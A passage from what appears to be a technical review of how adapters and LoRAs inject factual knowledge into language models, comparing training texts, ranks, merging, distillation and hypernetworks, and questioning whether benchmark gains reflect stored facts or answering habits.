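The same triples raised PubMedBERT's PubMedQA score by 7.0 points and lowered SciBERT's by 2.7. SciBERT's drop is smaller than its standard deviation, so it may be noise, but it is not a gain. Without MoP, PubMedBERT was the best of the three models on each of the other five tests but the worst on PubMedQA, so part of its gain may reflect an unusually low starting score.

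On other tests the gains were smaller but steadier. With MoP, the three models rose by 3 to 4 points on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, with PubMedBERT going from 35.08 to 38.02. On MedNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one clinical sentence follows from another, PubMedBERT rose by only half a point.

In one experiment, Meng and colleagues moved entities at random between the 20 groups, which broke up more and more triples until only 8.9% of the original number remained for training. Scores on PubMedQA and on BioASQ, another biomedical question set, got worse as the shuffling increased. This suggests that the triples contributed to the gains, although the shuffled adapters also had far less training.

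According to Fichtl and colleagues, KEBLM draws on several kinds of knowledge and is further trained on a large collection of ordinary text. That extra training could account for part of its 7.8-point gain for BioBERT on PubMedQA. DAKI, an earlier system that combined several knowledge sources, raised BioBERT's score on MedNLI from 82.42 to 83.41, while a fourth system, CPK, lowered the baseline score to 81.65. The survey's claim that such adapters consistently beat their base models is therefore a little too strong, and many entries in its table have no measure of variation between runs.

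### Which triples changed the model

Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, tried to find out which facts a model had actually taken in. They examined K-Adapter and ERNIE, a 2019 system that feeds knowledge-graph vectors into BERT. Their probe works like this:

1. Run each entity's name, such as "Adam Smith" or "Kirkcaldy", through the base model and record its vector. Do the same with the enhanced model.
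2. Train a small network to turn the base model's vectors into the enhanced model's. To produce Adam Smith's new vector, the network can use his old one and the old vectors of his neighbours, meaning the entities that share a triple with him.
3. Read off how heavily the network relied on each neighbour. For each entity, the weights on its neighbours and on itself add up to 1.
4. Count a triple as integrated if its weight is above 0.1.

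The triple that gives Kirkcaldy as Adam Smith's birthplace had a weight of 0.108, so it barely qualified. The triple for Barack Obama's date of birth had a weight of about 7 × 10⁻³¹.

Both systems integrated fewer than 30% of their triples. K-Adapter integrated 10.09% overall, though its rate varied a lot by relation. It was 17.25% for "part of" triples and 10.95% for birthplaces, but only 0.12% for "country" triples and less than 0.01% for dates of birth and death.

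The probe ignores the names and directions of relations, and Hou and colleagues chose its 0.1 threshold by rule of thumb. Because an entity's weights add up to 1, at most nine of its links can exceed 0.1. An entity with a huge number of links, such as China, will therefore have most of them counted as not integrated, whatever the model learned. That may explain part of the low figure for "country".

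This does not explain why the weights for dates are close to zero. Hou and colleagues suggest that such models handle numbers and time badly. K-Adapter's training task offers another explanation. When a sentence gives someone's date of birth as 4 August 1961, the adapter only has to answer "date of birth", so it can get every such example right without storing any birth dates.

More sentences about a fact did not seem to help either. Across K-Adapter's triples, the number of training sentences for a triple had practically no correlation with its weight (−0.0055). Hou and colleagues conclude that a larger corpus would not by itself produce a better model. That is a reasonable guess, but they compared triples within one corpus and did not train on a larger one.

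They then retrained K-Adapter on only the 10.09% of its sentences that corresponded to integrated triples. Its F1 rose from 75.94 to 75.95 on OpenEntity and fell from 76.69 to 76.59 on FIGER, compared with training on all the sentences. Training on only the other sentences hurt performance more. Results were similar when they removed more than a third of ERNIE's entity vectors. Its score rose by 1.4 points on OpenEntity and fell by 0.5 on FIGER.

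The discarded sentences may have taught K-Adapter nothing, or they may have taught it something that entity typing doesn't need, since labeling Obama a person doesn't require his birth date. In either case, K-Adapter's typing score would be much the same with a tenth of the material, so that score is a poor guide to how many facts an adapter holds.

### Matching facts, random facts and noise

In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked more directly whether the facts need to be relevant. They tested five systems, including ERNIE, that find the entities mentioned in a sentence, look them up in a knowledge graph and feed the results into the model along with the sentence. None is an adapter in the sense used here.

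Fu and colleagues ran each system with its normal, matching facts and again with facts picked at random from the same graph, both while fine-tuning the model and while testing it. For three of the systems they also replaced the facts with random numbers. They repeated every run with five random seeds. A selection of the F1 scores:

| System and test | Base model, no facts | Matching facts | Random facts | Random numbers |
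|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, finding medical terms | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| K-BERT, finding names in financial news | 86.1 | 87.49 | 87.35 | 87.15 |
| ERNIE, OpenEntity | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| LUKE, SQuAD reading comprehension | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |
| ERNIE, TACRED | 66.00 | 63.79 | 63.73 | Not reported |
| ERNIE, FewRel | 84.89 | 87.87 | 85.62 | Not reported |

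Scores with matching and random facts differed by at most 0.15 points in every row but the last. When Fu and colleagues gave one trained ERNIE random facts instead of matching ones, its answers stayed the same on more than 99.6% of the TACRED examples.

FewRel, another relation-classification test, is the exception, with a gap of 2.25 points. Fu and colleagues distrust this result because the entities in FewRel's questions are the same ones the system looks up in Wikidata, and the labels are Wikidata relations, so the injected vectors may reveal the answer. That is a fair concern about the test, but the result also means the model could use a relevant fact when that fact answered the question.

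Fu and colleagues suggest, as one of several hypotheses, that random numbers help in the same way as other methods of adding noise to the training data, which keep a model from fitting its examples too closely. On OpenEntity, all three kinds of added material narrowed the gap between ERNIE's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. The comparison with the base models also needs care, because those scores come from earlier papers. LUKE, for instance, builds on RoBERTa, but its baseline in the table is BERT-large.

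They had more success with simpler facts, attaching a short category label to each entity, such as "Grumpy Cat, cat, animal", instead of full triples. On FewRel, BERT scored 87.34 with the right labels and 83.43 with random ones. On TACRED, it scored 66.54 with the right labels and 61.04 with random ones, but the random runs varied by almost 9 points and BERT alone scored 66.00. ChatGPT answered 46 of 50 questions correctly with the labels and 44 without them, too small a difference to support a conclusion.

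The developers of the five systems do not seem to have published a reply. They could point out that the study changed only the facts supplied during fine-tuning and testing. The random-fact runs kept what ERNIE and LUKE had learned from entities during their original pretraining. Adapters are closer to that untested case, since they store facts in weights before fine-tuning begins. The study shows that a system built to use facts can beat its base model without using them, which is a reason to run the same check on adapters, but it does not show that adapters fail to learn facts.

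To check whether an adapter's gains come from the facts it was trained on, one could train a second adapter in exactly the same way on triples with their objects shuffled, so that Dante's birthplace might be given as Kirkcaldy. Any gap between the two adapters would have to come from the true facts. Wang and colleagues, Wold, and Meng and colleagues did not run this check.

### Why a better label need not mean a better page

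Even if an adapter passes that check and its facts improve its short answers, there are several reasons why its free-form text might not improve.

Unlike a request for a biography, a short question specifies which fact is needed. An adapter that responds to "Adam Smith, place of birth" may therefore not respond to a half-written sentence about his childhood.

When a model picks from a short list of options, a small change in scores can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Wang and colleagues noticed that when RoBERTa chose the wrong relation, the right one often scored nearly as high. For a TACRED sentence that calls Bill Martin the "co-founder of ShopperTrak", RoBERTa gave 10.0 to "no relation" and 8.5 to "founded by". K-Adapter gave "founded by" 10.2 and answered correctly. This required no knowledge of Martin, because the answer was in the sentence. When a model writes a birth year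 from memory, there are hundreds of candidates and no sentence to read it from. A score change of the same size would usually leave a wrong year in first place, much as Wold's adapters improved the top 100 guesses without improving the first.

A label is also a single answer, whereas a page of text contains many claims that the adapter's training never covered. For example, a biography might contain 20 claims, 8 of them true. Suppose the adapter's triples cover 4 of the 20, and training raises the number the model gets right among those from 1 to 3. The model's score on a quiz about those four facts would rise from 25% to 75%, but the biography's factual precision would rise only from 40% to 50%. If the adapter also led the model to add five more claims, only one of them true, precision would be 44% (11 of 25).

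The reverse can also happen, because a classification test can miss facts that generated text needs. Dates hardly matter for entity typing, and K-Adapter kept its typing score although it had learned almost no dates, which a biography would need in its first sentence.

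## Training an adapter to hold facts

K-Adapter was trained only to name relations, but later projects train adapters to produce the facts themselves. This requires choosing the training text, the adapter's size and position in the model, whether to split the material among several adapters, and how to compute the weights. Researchers have mostly compared these options with closed-book questions, which the model answers without seeing the source document.

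### Choosing the training text

The simplest training text is the document itself. In *Learning Beyond the Surface*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) attached LoRAs to Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and trained them to predict the next word in several thousand documents on cancer biology or finance. This is called continued pretraining. They used GPT-4o mini to extract triples of subject, relation and object from the same documents, then gave the model a subject and a relation and checked whether it continued with the right object.

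Training on the original documents raised the scores by only a few percentage points. Cutting each document down to the sentences that stated its triples helped more. Training on the bare triples, one at a time, raised exact matches to 97.2–99.0%. A LoRA can therefore store the facts, but ordinary prose is a poor way to teach them. However, the test prompt was a training example with its last part missing, so the near-perfect scores show that the model had memorised strings, not that it could use the facts in a sentence.

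In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for a better format for the training text. They took the introductions of 15 recent machine-learning papers, which the base models did not know, and had GPT-4.1 turn each one into question-answer pairs, summaries or rewrites. They trained a rank-16 LoRA on each kind of text and asked 450 questions about the papers. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 10. The lengths below are in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

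| Training text per paper | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original introduction | 3.19 | 4.59 | 947 |
| 40 question-answer pairs | 5.89 | 5.41 | 1,401 |
| Original and 40 pairs | 6.30 | 5.37 | 1,841 |
| 8 summaries and 40 pairs | 6.38 | 5.66 | 2,995 |
| 4 rewrites and 40 pairs | 6.65 | 5.43 | 3,004 |
| All of these | 6.82 | 5.61 | 4,088 |

The question-answer pairs are only 50% longer than the introduction, so the extra text probably explains little of Llama's gain. Practice at answering questions may explain more, since the test also consisted of questions, as Back and colleagues point out. Mixing formats helped Llama but hardly helped Qwen. In the scoring instructions, the range for mostly correct answers starts at 7, and even the best average, 6.82, falls just short of it.

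Generated questions can also overlap with the test questions. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which a model writes four short question-answer pairs for every 64 words of a document. A loose similarity check matched 13 to 88 of the generated questions to test questions, less than 0.6% of the total. Back and colleagues do not report such a check.

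### More text, written in more ways

Back and colleagues expanded each introduction about fourfold. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, expanded their documents by up to 4,000 times and got some of the strongest results of the year. Their method repeatedly runs seven fixed prompts, which ask a model to rewrite a passage as a list of key concepts, a mind map, a list of implications, a set of analytical questions and answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. The target model then trains on all the output.

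Tang and colleagues compared SPA with more elaborate methods on the same amount of text. Active Reading first has a model devise study strategies for each document. EntiGraph has a model list the entities in a document and write about how they are related. SQuAD asks short questions about Wikipedia passages, QuALITY asks multiple-choice questions about long passages, and MultiHop-RAG asks questions that draw on several articles. The figures are percentages of correct closed-book answers:

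| Test and model | Before training | Generated questions only | Best rival method | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.31 | 89.63 | 90.25 (Active Reading) | 91.27 |
| QuALITY, Llama-3-8B | 39.27 | 52.33 | 56.22 (EntiGraph) | 57.03 |
| MultiHop-RAG, Llama-3-8B | 73.16 | Not reported | 84.44 (Active Reading) | 88.36 |

On SQuAD, the amount of text mattered more than the method. Accuracy was 58.2% with five generated texts per passage and 70.74% with 27. With 3,200 texts per passage, SPA scored within 0.11 points of the untrained model when that model had the passage in its prompt, and training on plain generated questions scored less than two points below SPA. Variety also helped. SEAL, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the text, did better than SPA when there was little text but levelled off at 74.23%, and its texts were much more repetitive.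 Tang and colleagues study continued pretraining in general, not adapters, so a small LoRA may not absorb hundreds of millions of tokens as well.

Their scoring also provides very little evidence about longer text, because they graded only the first paragraph of each output on SQuAD and only the first sentence on MultiHop-RAG. They limited the SQuAD grading because the models often answered correctly and then added irrelevant material. One model correctly gave 1981 as the year Chrysler ended a line of luxury cars, then made up another question about the oil crisis and answered it.

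Rewriting can introduce errors as well. One of their published examples starts from a short paragraph about Sunnyside, a neighbourhood of Fresno, California. The prompts tell the model to add nothing, yet its "key concepts" version includes three claims that aren't in the original: Fresno is the fifth-largest city in the state, the local golf course has scenic views, and two of the neighbourhood's main roads are its boundaries. An adapter trained on this text could repeat all three in an article about Sunnyside, and a quiz based on the original paragraph might not test any of them. Back and colleagues found that questions written by GPT-4.1 produced better adapters than questions written by the 8-billion-weight base models, so a stronger writing model is worth its cost. Checking the generated text against the source before training is also worthwhile.

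A broader quiz helps somewhat. In *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built one from 12,290 facts in the "Did you know" column on Wikipedia's front page. For example, Kanye West first wrote the chorus of "Gold Digger" from a female point of view. The questions on this fact ask for the song or the point of view, and some are reworded or describe West without naming him. In their experiments, models that predict the next word were 23% less accurate on the direct questions than smaller models that fill in blanks using the words on both sides. This is a disadvantage for anyone who wants an adapter to improve a biography, because most current systems for writing text are next-word models.

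### Rank and capacity

To measure how much a LoRA can hold, Back and colleagues used two sets of facts that no model could already have learned as true. PhoneBook pairs invented names with invented phone numbers, and an answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. CounterFact contains false statements, such as "Paris is in Italy", that the adapter has to make the model accept. The researchers trained LoRAs with ranks from 2 to 1,024 on between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens of these facts.

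Higher ranks held more. At any given rank, scores stayed high up to a certain number of facts and then fell sharply. Back and colleagues also calculated how efficiently each rank used its weights:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{T_{\max}}{N_{\text{params}}}$$

Here *T*<sub>max</sub> is the largest number of tokens an adapter could learn while scoring above a chosen threshold, and *N*<sub>params</sub> is its number of trainable weights. Efficiency peaked at low ranks, typically rank 4. A rank-1,024 LoRA has 256 times as many weights as a rank-4 one, but it learned far fewer than 256 times as many tokens.

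However, the tests stopped at 20,000 tokens, so the formula understates the efficiency of the largest adapters if they could have held more. Each run also lasted only 1,500 training steps. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained adapters for up to 256,000 steps and found that capacity readings taken after 16,000 steps were still 14% to 34% too low. Back and colleagues' figures therefore indicate what a short training run achieves, not the most a LoRA could store.

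### Which layers to adapt

Back and colleagues also tried adapting only part of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. LoRAs on the first 16 layers generally held more facts than LoRAs on the last 16, and on CounterFact they occasionally did better than LoRAs on all 32. LoRAs on the feed-forward parts beat LoRAs on the attention parts in every setting, which fits the evidence that feed-forward parts work like a lookup table.

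The feed-forward result also has a simpler explanation. Llama's feed-forward matrices are larger than its attention matrices, so at equal rank a LoRA on them has about twice as many weights (55,296 per layer for each unit of rank, versus 26,624 for attention). A fair test would give the attention LoRA twice the rank. The comparison of early and late layers doesn't have this problem, because all 32 layers are the same size.

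Some of the partial adapters failed to train reliably on PhoneBook, so Back and colleagues went back to adapting every layer for their other experiments. They also tried DoRA and PiSSA, two variants of LoRA, but neither was consistently better.

### One adapter or several

If small adapters use their weights most efficiently, it makes sense to divide a large body of facts among several of them. Back and colleagues tested this on 64,000 tokens of PhoneBook entries. They trained one rank-32 LoRA on all the entries and eight rank-4 LoRAs on an eighth each, with the same total number of weights. For each question, they switched on the small adapter that had learned the answer. Accuracy stayed high with the small adapters but not with the large one, which had to hold all the entries.

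The large adapter probably had enough capacity to store the phone numbers. A ten-digit phone number carries about 33 bits of information, and 64,000 tokens is roughly 2,500 entries, or about 83,000 bits. A rank-32 LoRA on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 84 million weights, so even at one bit per weight it could hold about a thousand times that much. Too little training is a likelier cause than too little capacity. In 1,500 steps of eight examples, the large adapter would have trained on each entry about five times. If each small adapter had the same number of steps, as the paper's settings indicate, it would have trained on each of its entries almost 40 times. The experiment does not separate the benefit of dividing the facts from that of more practice on each one.

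In real use, a program must choose an adapter for each question, a step called routing. Back and colleagues gave each of the 15 papers its own LoRA and chose the one whose paper was closest in meaning to the question, much as retrieval chooses a passage. This did worse than a single LoRA trained on all 15 papers. A wrong choice hurts the answer because the model then uses an adapter trained on a different paper.

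One way to reduce the risk is to fetch the three likeliest adapters and merge them. Parametric retrieval-augmented generation, a 2025 method, also merges adapters that it has fetched for each question. Back and colleagues compared several ways to merge:

- Adding the corrections together ruined the answers, because three corrections at full strength change the model far more than any one of them did in training. Dividing the sum by three repaired most of the damage.
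- Averaging the narrow matrices *A* and *B* separately worked about as well as the divided sum.
- A method called TIES did best. It sets the smallest changes in each adapter to zero, finds the direction, up or down, that dominates for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction.

With TIES, the merged adapters roughly matched the single LoRA. But in another test, Back and colleagues merged one to five adapters, always including the ones that held the answers, and scores fell with each additional adapter.

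Dividing a single long document among several adapters was even worse. On NarrativeQA, which asks about whole stories, Llama-3.1-8B scored 13.08 with no adapter, 27.05 with one LoRA for the whole story, and 22.42 with the three best of the LoRAs for individual chunks. The scores measure word overlap with reference answers, on a scale of 0 to 100. On QuALITY's multiple-choice questions, the two approaches tied at 42.42%. A biography is more like NarrativeQA because it has to connect facts from different parts of the source, so a single adapter for each subject looks safer.

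### Learning from a model that can see the document

Context distillation gives an adapter less credit for copying a document's style than next-word training does. It uses two copies of the same model. The teacher has the document in its prompt. The student does not, but it has an adapter, and training adjusts that adapter until the student answers as the teacher does:

$$\min_{\theta_c}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\ \|\ p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

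Here *c* is the document, *x* is a question about it, *y* is the teacher's answer, θ stands for the original weights and θ<sub>*c*</sub> for the weights with the adapter. KL measures how far apart the two models' word probabilities are, and is zero when they agree. In an answer about Dante, the student can already predict "was born in" nearly as well as the teacher, so those words add little to the KL, while "Florence" adds a lot because only the teacher is given the document.

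*Where Should a Document Live* (2026) compared the two kinds of training using rank-64 LoRAs on Qwen3-8B, with one LoRA for each document and everything else the same:

| Test | Distillation | Next-word training |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | 75.2 | 72.6 |
| QuALITY | 73.7 | 70.7 |
| QASPER | 50.3 | 46.9 |
| FinQA | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| TechQA | 74.8 | 73.2 |

Distillation won on all five tests, by 3.7 points on average, although the TechQA gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

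Distillation can also train the student to continue documents, a task closer to writing than answering questions is. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) splits each document at the end of a sentence. The teacher reads the first part and predicts the second. The student must make the same predictions without the first part, so it has to learn whatever in that part helps to predict the rest.

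The text given to the teacher also affects the student's accuracy. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), students answered 75% of questions correctly when the teacher had only the article and 89% when it also had a worked answer.

Researchers disagree about whether the student should train on its own output or the teacher's. Training on its own output prepares the student for the situations it will meet in use, and often works better for teaching skills. But *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that, on two sets of questions about documents, this taught facts less well than training on the teacher's output. The gap was largest for documents with the most information the student could not have guessed. This is probably because a student that does not know Dante's birthplace will rarely write a sentence that states it correctly, so it gets little practice at giving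 the right answer.

### Writing an adapter in one pass

Distillation takes from under a minute to several minutes per document, mostly because each document needs its own questions and training run. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, that reads a document and outputs a finished LoRA:

1. The frozen base model reads the document, and the program records the vectors for every token at every layer.
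2. For each layer, the hypernetwork condenses that layer's vectors into eight summary vectors, however long the document is.
3. It turns each summary vector into one row of *A* and one column of *B*. The result is a rank-8 LoRA for one matrix in the layer's feed-forward part.
4. If the document is long, the program splits it into chunks and makes a LoRA for each. It stacks these into one LoRA, whose rank is eight times the number of chunks.
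5. The base model uses the LoRA to answer questions without the document.

Stacking has the same effect as adding the corrections together, which ruined the answers in Back and colleagues' tests. Doc-to-LoRA probably avoids the problem because the last 20,000 steps of its training included documents split into as many as eight chunks.

The hypernetwork has 309 million weights and learns by distillation. Charakorn and colleagues collected about 3.2 million texts and had a larger model write questions about most of them. The base model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, answered each question with the text in its prompt. Training then adjusted the hypernetwork until its LoRAs led the base model to give similar answers without the text. This took about five days on eight high-end graphics processors, and a different base model needs its own training run. After training, the hypernetwork writes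 a LoRA in about 0.2 seconds.

The results below are percentages of the score the same model reached with the document in its prompt. The scores measure word overlap with reference answers. The last column shows ordinary distillation with 20 generated questions on the first three tests and 25 on the others.

| Test | Doc-to-LoRA | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.5% | 68.9% |
| DROP | 65.5% | 50.4% |
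| ROPES | 90.6% | 77.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 85.7% | 74.5% |
| MultiFieldQA | 48.1% | 52.8% |
| QASPER | 53.4% | 48.0% |

The first three tests use short passages and the others use long documents. Doc-to-LoRA beat distillation on five of the six, but on two of the long-document tests it performed only about half as well as the model did with the text in its context. With Mistral 7B as the base model, no method of this kind did much better on long documents than the model did without the document.

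Charakorn and colleagues also distilled on the test question itself. On the long documents, this reached 90% to 104% of the score with the document in the prompt, so a rank-8 LoRA can easily hold the answer to a known question. Training an adapter for questions not known in advance is much harder, and an open request for a biography involves many such questions.

Later systems change the design. *Internalizer* (2026) shares most of its hypernetwork between base models, so adapting it to a new model takes little compute. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the LoRA weights for all layers together instead of one layer at a time. *Latent Merger* (2026) combines the hypernetwork's summaries of several documents, then generates a single LoRA from them. This worked better than the standard ways of merging finished LoRAs on questions that involve several documents.

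Doc-to-LoRA's text tests are all question answering, with prompts that ask for only the answer, so they do not show whether the adapter would improve a paragraph. The scoring also favours short answers. On SQuAD with Mistral 7B, an earlier hypernetwork called Generative Adapter scored 0.632 on the combined overlap measure, compared with 0.515 for Doc-to-LoRA and 0.519 for the base model with the passage in its prompt. Generative Adapter scored higher because its answers were shorter, even though they contained only 64% of the reference wording, against 84% for Doc-to-LoRA and 92% for the base model.

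## Checking whether the facts are in the adapter

Researchers trained most of the adapters in the last section on questions and answers about a document, then tested them with more questions. An adapter can do well on such a test by learning the document's facts, but also by learning habits that help with any document, such as answering in two or three words or copying the relevant phrase from a passage in the prompt. An adapter that learned only those habits would not contain facts such as where Dante was born.

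### One adapter for each passage

The difference matters a good deal for parametric retrieval-augmented generation, which uses adapters in place of the passages that ordinary retrieval puts in the prompt. Su, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced the method, which works like this:

1. Before any question arrives, the language model rewrites each passage once and writes three question-answer pairs about it.
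2. A separate rank-2 LoRA for each passage, attached to the model's feed-forward parts, trains on this material in a single pass.
3. When a question arrives, a keyword search fetches the three most relevant passages.
4. The program adds together the corrections from those three passages' adapters, and the model answers with no passage in its prompt.

The prompt stays short, but by Su and colleagues' count each passage needs 4.72 MB of storage with Llama-3-8B. They tested the method on four sets of questions about Wikipedia and the web. These are Llama-3-8B's scores on token F1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100:

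| Test | Passages in the prompt | Adapters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.7 | 39.3 | 42.6 |
| HotpotQA | 22.8 | 35.6 | 45.6 |
| PopQA | 16.1 | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 35.5 | 45.4 | 47.3 |

It is odd that the adapters beat the passages, because an adapter can hold at most what its passage contains. Another experiment by Su and colleagues suggests a reason. Before training on any passage, they warmed up the LoRA on 600 question-answer pairs from the benchmarks' own training sets. The pairs did not come from the passages or overlap with the test questions, yet scores rose in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. Llama-3-8B's score on ComplexWebQuestions rose from 45.4 to 55.9. The warm-up probably taught the model what sort of answer the benchmarks expect.

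### How short answers raise token F1

Token F1 combines precision and recall as before, but computes them from the words that an answer shares with the reference answer. Extra words therefore lower precision even when they add true information.

*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wu and Han, 2025), a separate project from SPA, gives an example from a news story about the singer Tamar Braxton. The question is what she fractured in an accident, and the reference answer is "her nose".

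| Method | Answer | Correct? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage, no adapter | Tamar Braxton fractured her ankle in an accident | No | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Passage in the prompt | her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth | Yes | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Adapter only | her nose | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The wrong answer gets credit for the word "her". The longer correct answer scores only 0.11 more than the wrong answer and a third as much as the short correct answer. An adapter trained on brief answers therefore has an advantage on this measure regardless of which facts it contains, as Generative Adapter did in the comparison with Doc-to-LoRA.

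Tang and colleagues repeated the four tests with a different score. A judge model decided whether each answer contained the reference answer or an equivalent, and it agreed with human labels on 96.7% of 300 answers. They also took the worked examples out of the prompts and the adapters' training data, since those could teach a format. The average percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Neither | Adapters only | Passages in the prompt | Both |
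|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.0 | 25.6 | 28.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.9 | 20.2 | 24.1 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.9 | 33.3 | 31.3 | 34.4 |

The adapters now beat the retrieved passages only with the largest model, and partly because retrieval was poor. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 22.7% of the questions correctly with the passages that the search found, and 57.0% when Tang and colleagues supplied the right passages.

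### News the models had not seen

The models' pretraining data very likely included Wikipedia, so some of their correct answers may have come from pretraining. Tang and colleagues therefore collected 300 news articles from 2025, published after the models' training data ended, and had a larger model write 600 questions about them. Half of the questions required one fact and half required combining several. The researchers gave each model the right passages, the right adapters, or both, without a search step.

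| Model | Neither | Adapters only | Passages in the prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.5 | 13.5 | 64.2 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8 | 20.3 | 69.8 | 77.2 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the passages added 54 points and the adapters added 4.5, about 8% as much. Most of the facts did not reach the weights, though some seem to have, since the model answered the Braxton question correctly with the adapter but not without it.

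Tang and colleagues trained their adapters very lightly. They kept the original recipe of rank 2, one rewrite and three question-answer pairs per passage, so each adapter saw only a handful of training examples, once each. The distilled rank-64 adapters in *Where Should a Document Live* were trained with 20 generated questions for each chunk of a document. Averaged over its five tests, Qwen3-8B scored 24.9 with no document, 64.5 with the document's LoRA and 73.6 with the document in the prompt, so the LoRA gave about 81% of the improvement that the prompt gave. Learned answering habits could explain part of that gain. They are unlikely to explain the rise from 2.9 to 49.0 on FinQA, because it asks for figures calculated from companies' earnings reports, and a model cannot work out a company's revenue from good answering habits.

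Merging adapters undid much of this. When the program had to find the right document for each FinQA question, the model scored 34.5 with the best-matching adapter and 4.9 with three adapters averaged. Increasing the adapters' rank did not help. Parametric retrieval-augmented generation always merges several adapters, so it is vulnerable to the same problem.

Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation for Test-time Knowledge Enhancement*, tried to avoid storing an adapter for every passage. They trained a small hypernetwork, like the one in Doc-to-LoRA, that generates an adapter from the vector the language model computes at the passage's last token. The hypernetwork learns to imitate both the weights of adapters made the slow way and the predictions they lead to. For Qwen2.5-1.5B it takes up 7.71 MB, compared with 18.66 GB for the stored adapters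 in their experiments. They reported token F1 scores similar to or better than those of the original method.

On the news questions, however, the models did about as well with these generated adapters as with no adapter. Llama-3.2-1B scored 9.2% with them and 8.5% without, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 6.0% with them and 7.2% without. Tang and colleagues also compared the generated weights and found that adapters for two passages from the same article were no more alike than adapters for passages from unrelated articles. All of them were nearly identical. The network seems to have learned to produce one general-purpose adapter for almost any input. Tang and colleagues did not retrain the released network on news, so a version trained on more varied text might do better.

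### Knowing a document or reading it well

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, ran the most direct test of whether adapters learn facts or habits. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 12 question-answer pairs about each of 150 Wikipedia articles, 25 each from biology, computer science, economics, history, law and medicine. They trained one rank-8 LoRA per article on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the article together with eight of its pairs and repeating each of these eight examples about a thousand times. They tested each adapter on the other four questions, three factual and one true-or-false. The article contained the answers, so an adapter that had learned the article could give them.

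They tested the adapters in two main ways:

- In the open-book test, the prompt contained the article and one of the four questions. The score was token F1.
- In the cloze probe, the prompt contained no article. Each factual question became a sentence with a blank, and the score was the share of the missing words that the model supplied, which extra words cannot lower.

For each article they also tried control adapters, meaning adapters trained in exactly the same way on other articles. A control adapter has the same habits as the article's own adapter but has never seen the article's facts. Its result can be written as a share of the own adapter's gain:

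$$\text{share} = \frac{s_{\text{control}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

Here *s* is the average score with the control adapter, with no adapter, or with the article's own adapter. A share near 100% means that any adapter would have produced about the same gain, and a share near zero means that the gain depends on training on that particular article.

In one experiment with 30 of the articles, the scores were:

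| Adapter | Open-book F1 | Cloze recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.510 | 0.422 |
| Control (average of five) | 0.750 | 0.415 |
| The article's own | 0.818 | 0.507 |

Over a larger set of comparisons, the control adapters produced 82% of the open-book gain from the article's own adapter and 2% of its cloze gain. The confidence interval for the cloze share ran from −19% to 17%, so the true share could well be zero. Control adapters from the same field as the article produced 88% of the open-book gain.

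Most of the open-book gain was therefore a general skill at answering from a supplied text. Part of it may come only from the test format and scoring, since the base model had to answer in the adapters' training template instead of its usual chat format, and token F1 would penalise it for longer answers. Pulici and colleagues checked whether answer length distorted their scores, but only by comparing adapters with each other, not with the base model.

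The adapters learned some facts. Over all 150 articles, an article's own adapter raised cloze recall by 0.094, or about 42 more of the 450 blanks. That is a small gain for a thousand passes over each example, but the base model could already fill in many of the blanks correctly, as expected with Wikipedia, which left less room for improvement.

### What the adapter read

Pulici and colleagues also varied the text that accompanied each article's training questions. They added a closed-book test, in which the questions had the same format as in training but the prompt didn't include the article.

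| Training text | Open-book F1 | Closed-book F1 | Change in cloze recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.504 | 0.320 | |
| The article | 0.822 | 0.399 | +0.094 |
| The article rewritten in plain prose | 0.708 | 0.419 | +0.097 |
| Six facts from the article in a template | 0.649 | 0.443 | +0.034 |
| No text, only the questions and answers | 0.773 | 0.426 | −0.132 |

For adapters trained on the rewritten article or the template, the open-book prompt contained that text, so their scores in that column are not strictly comparable with the others.

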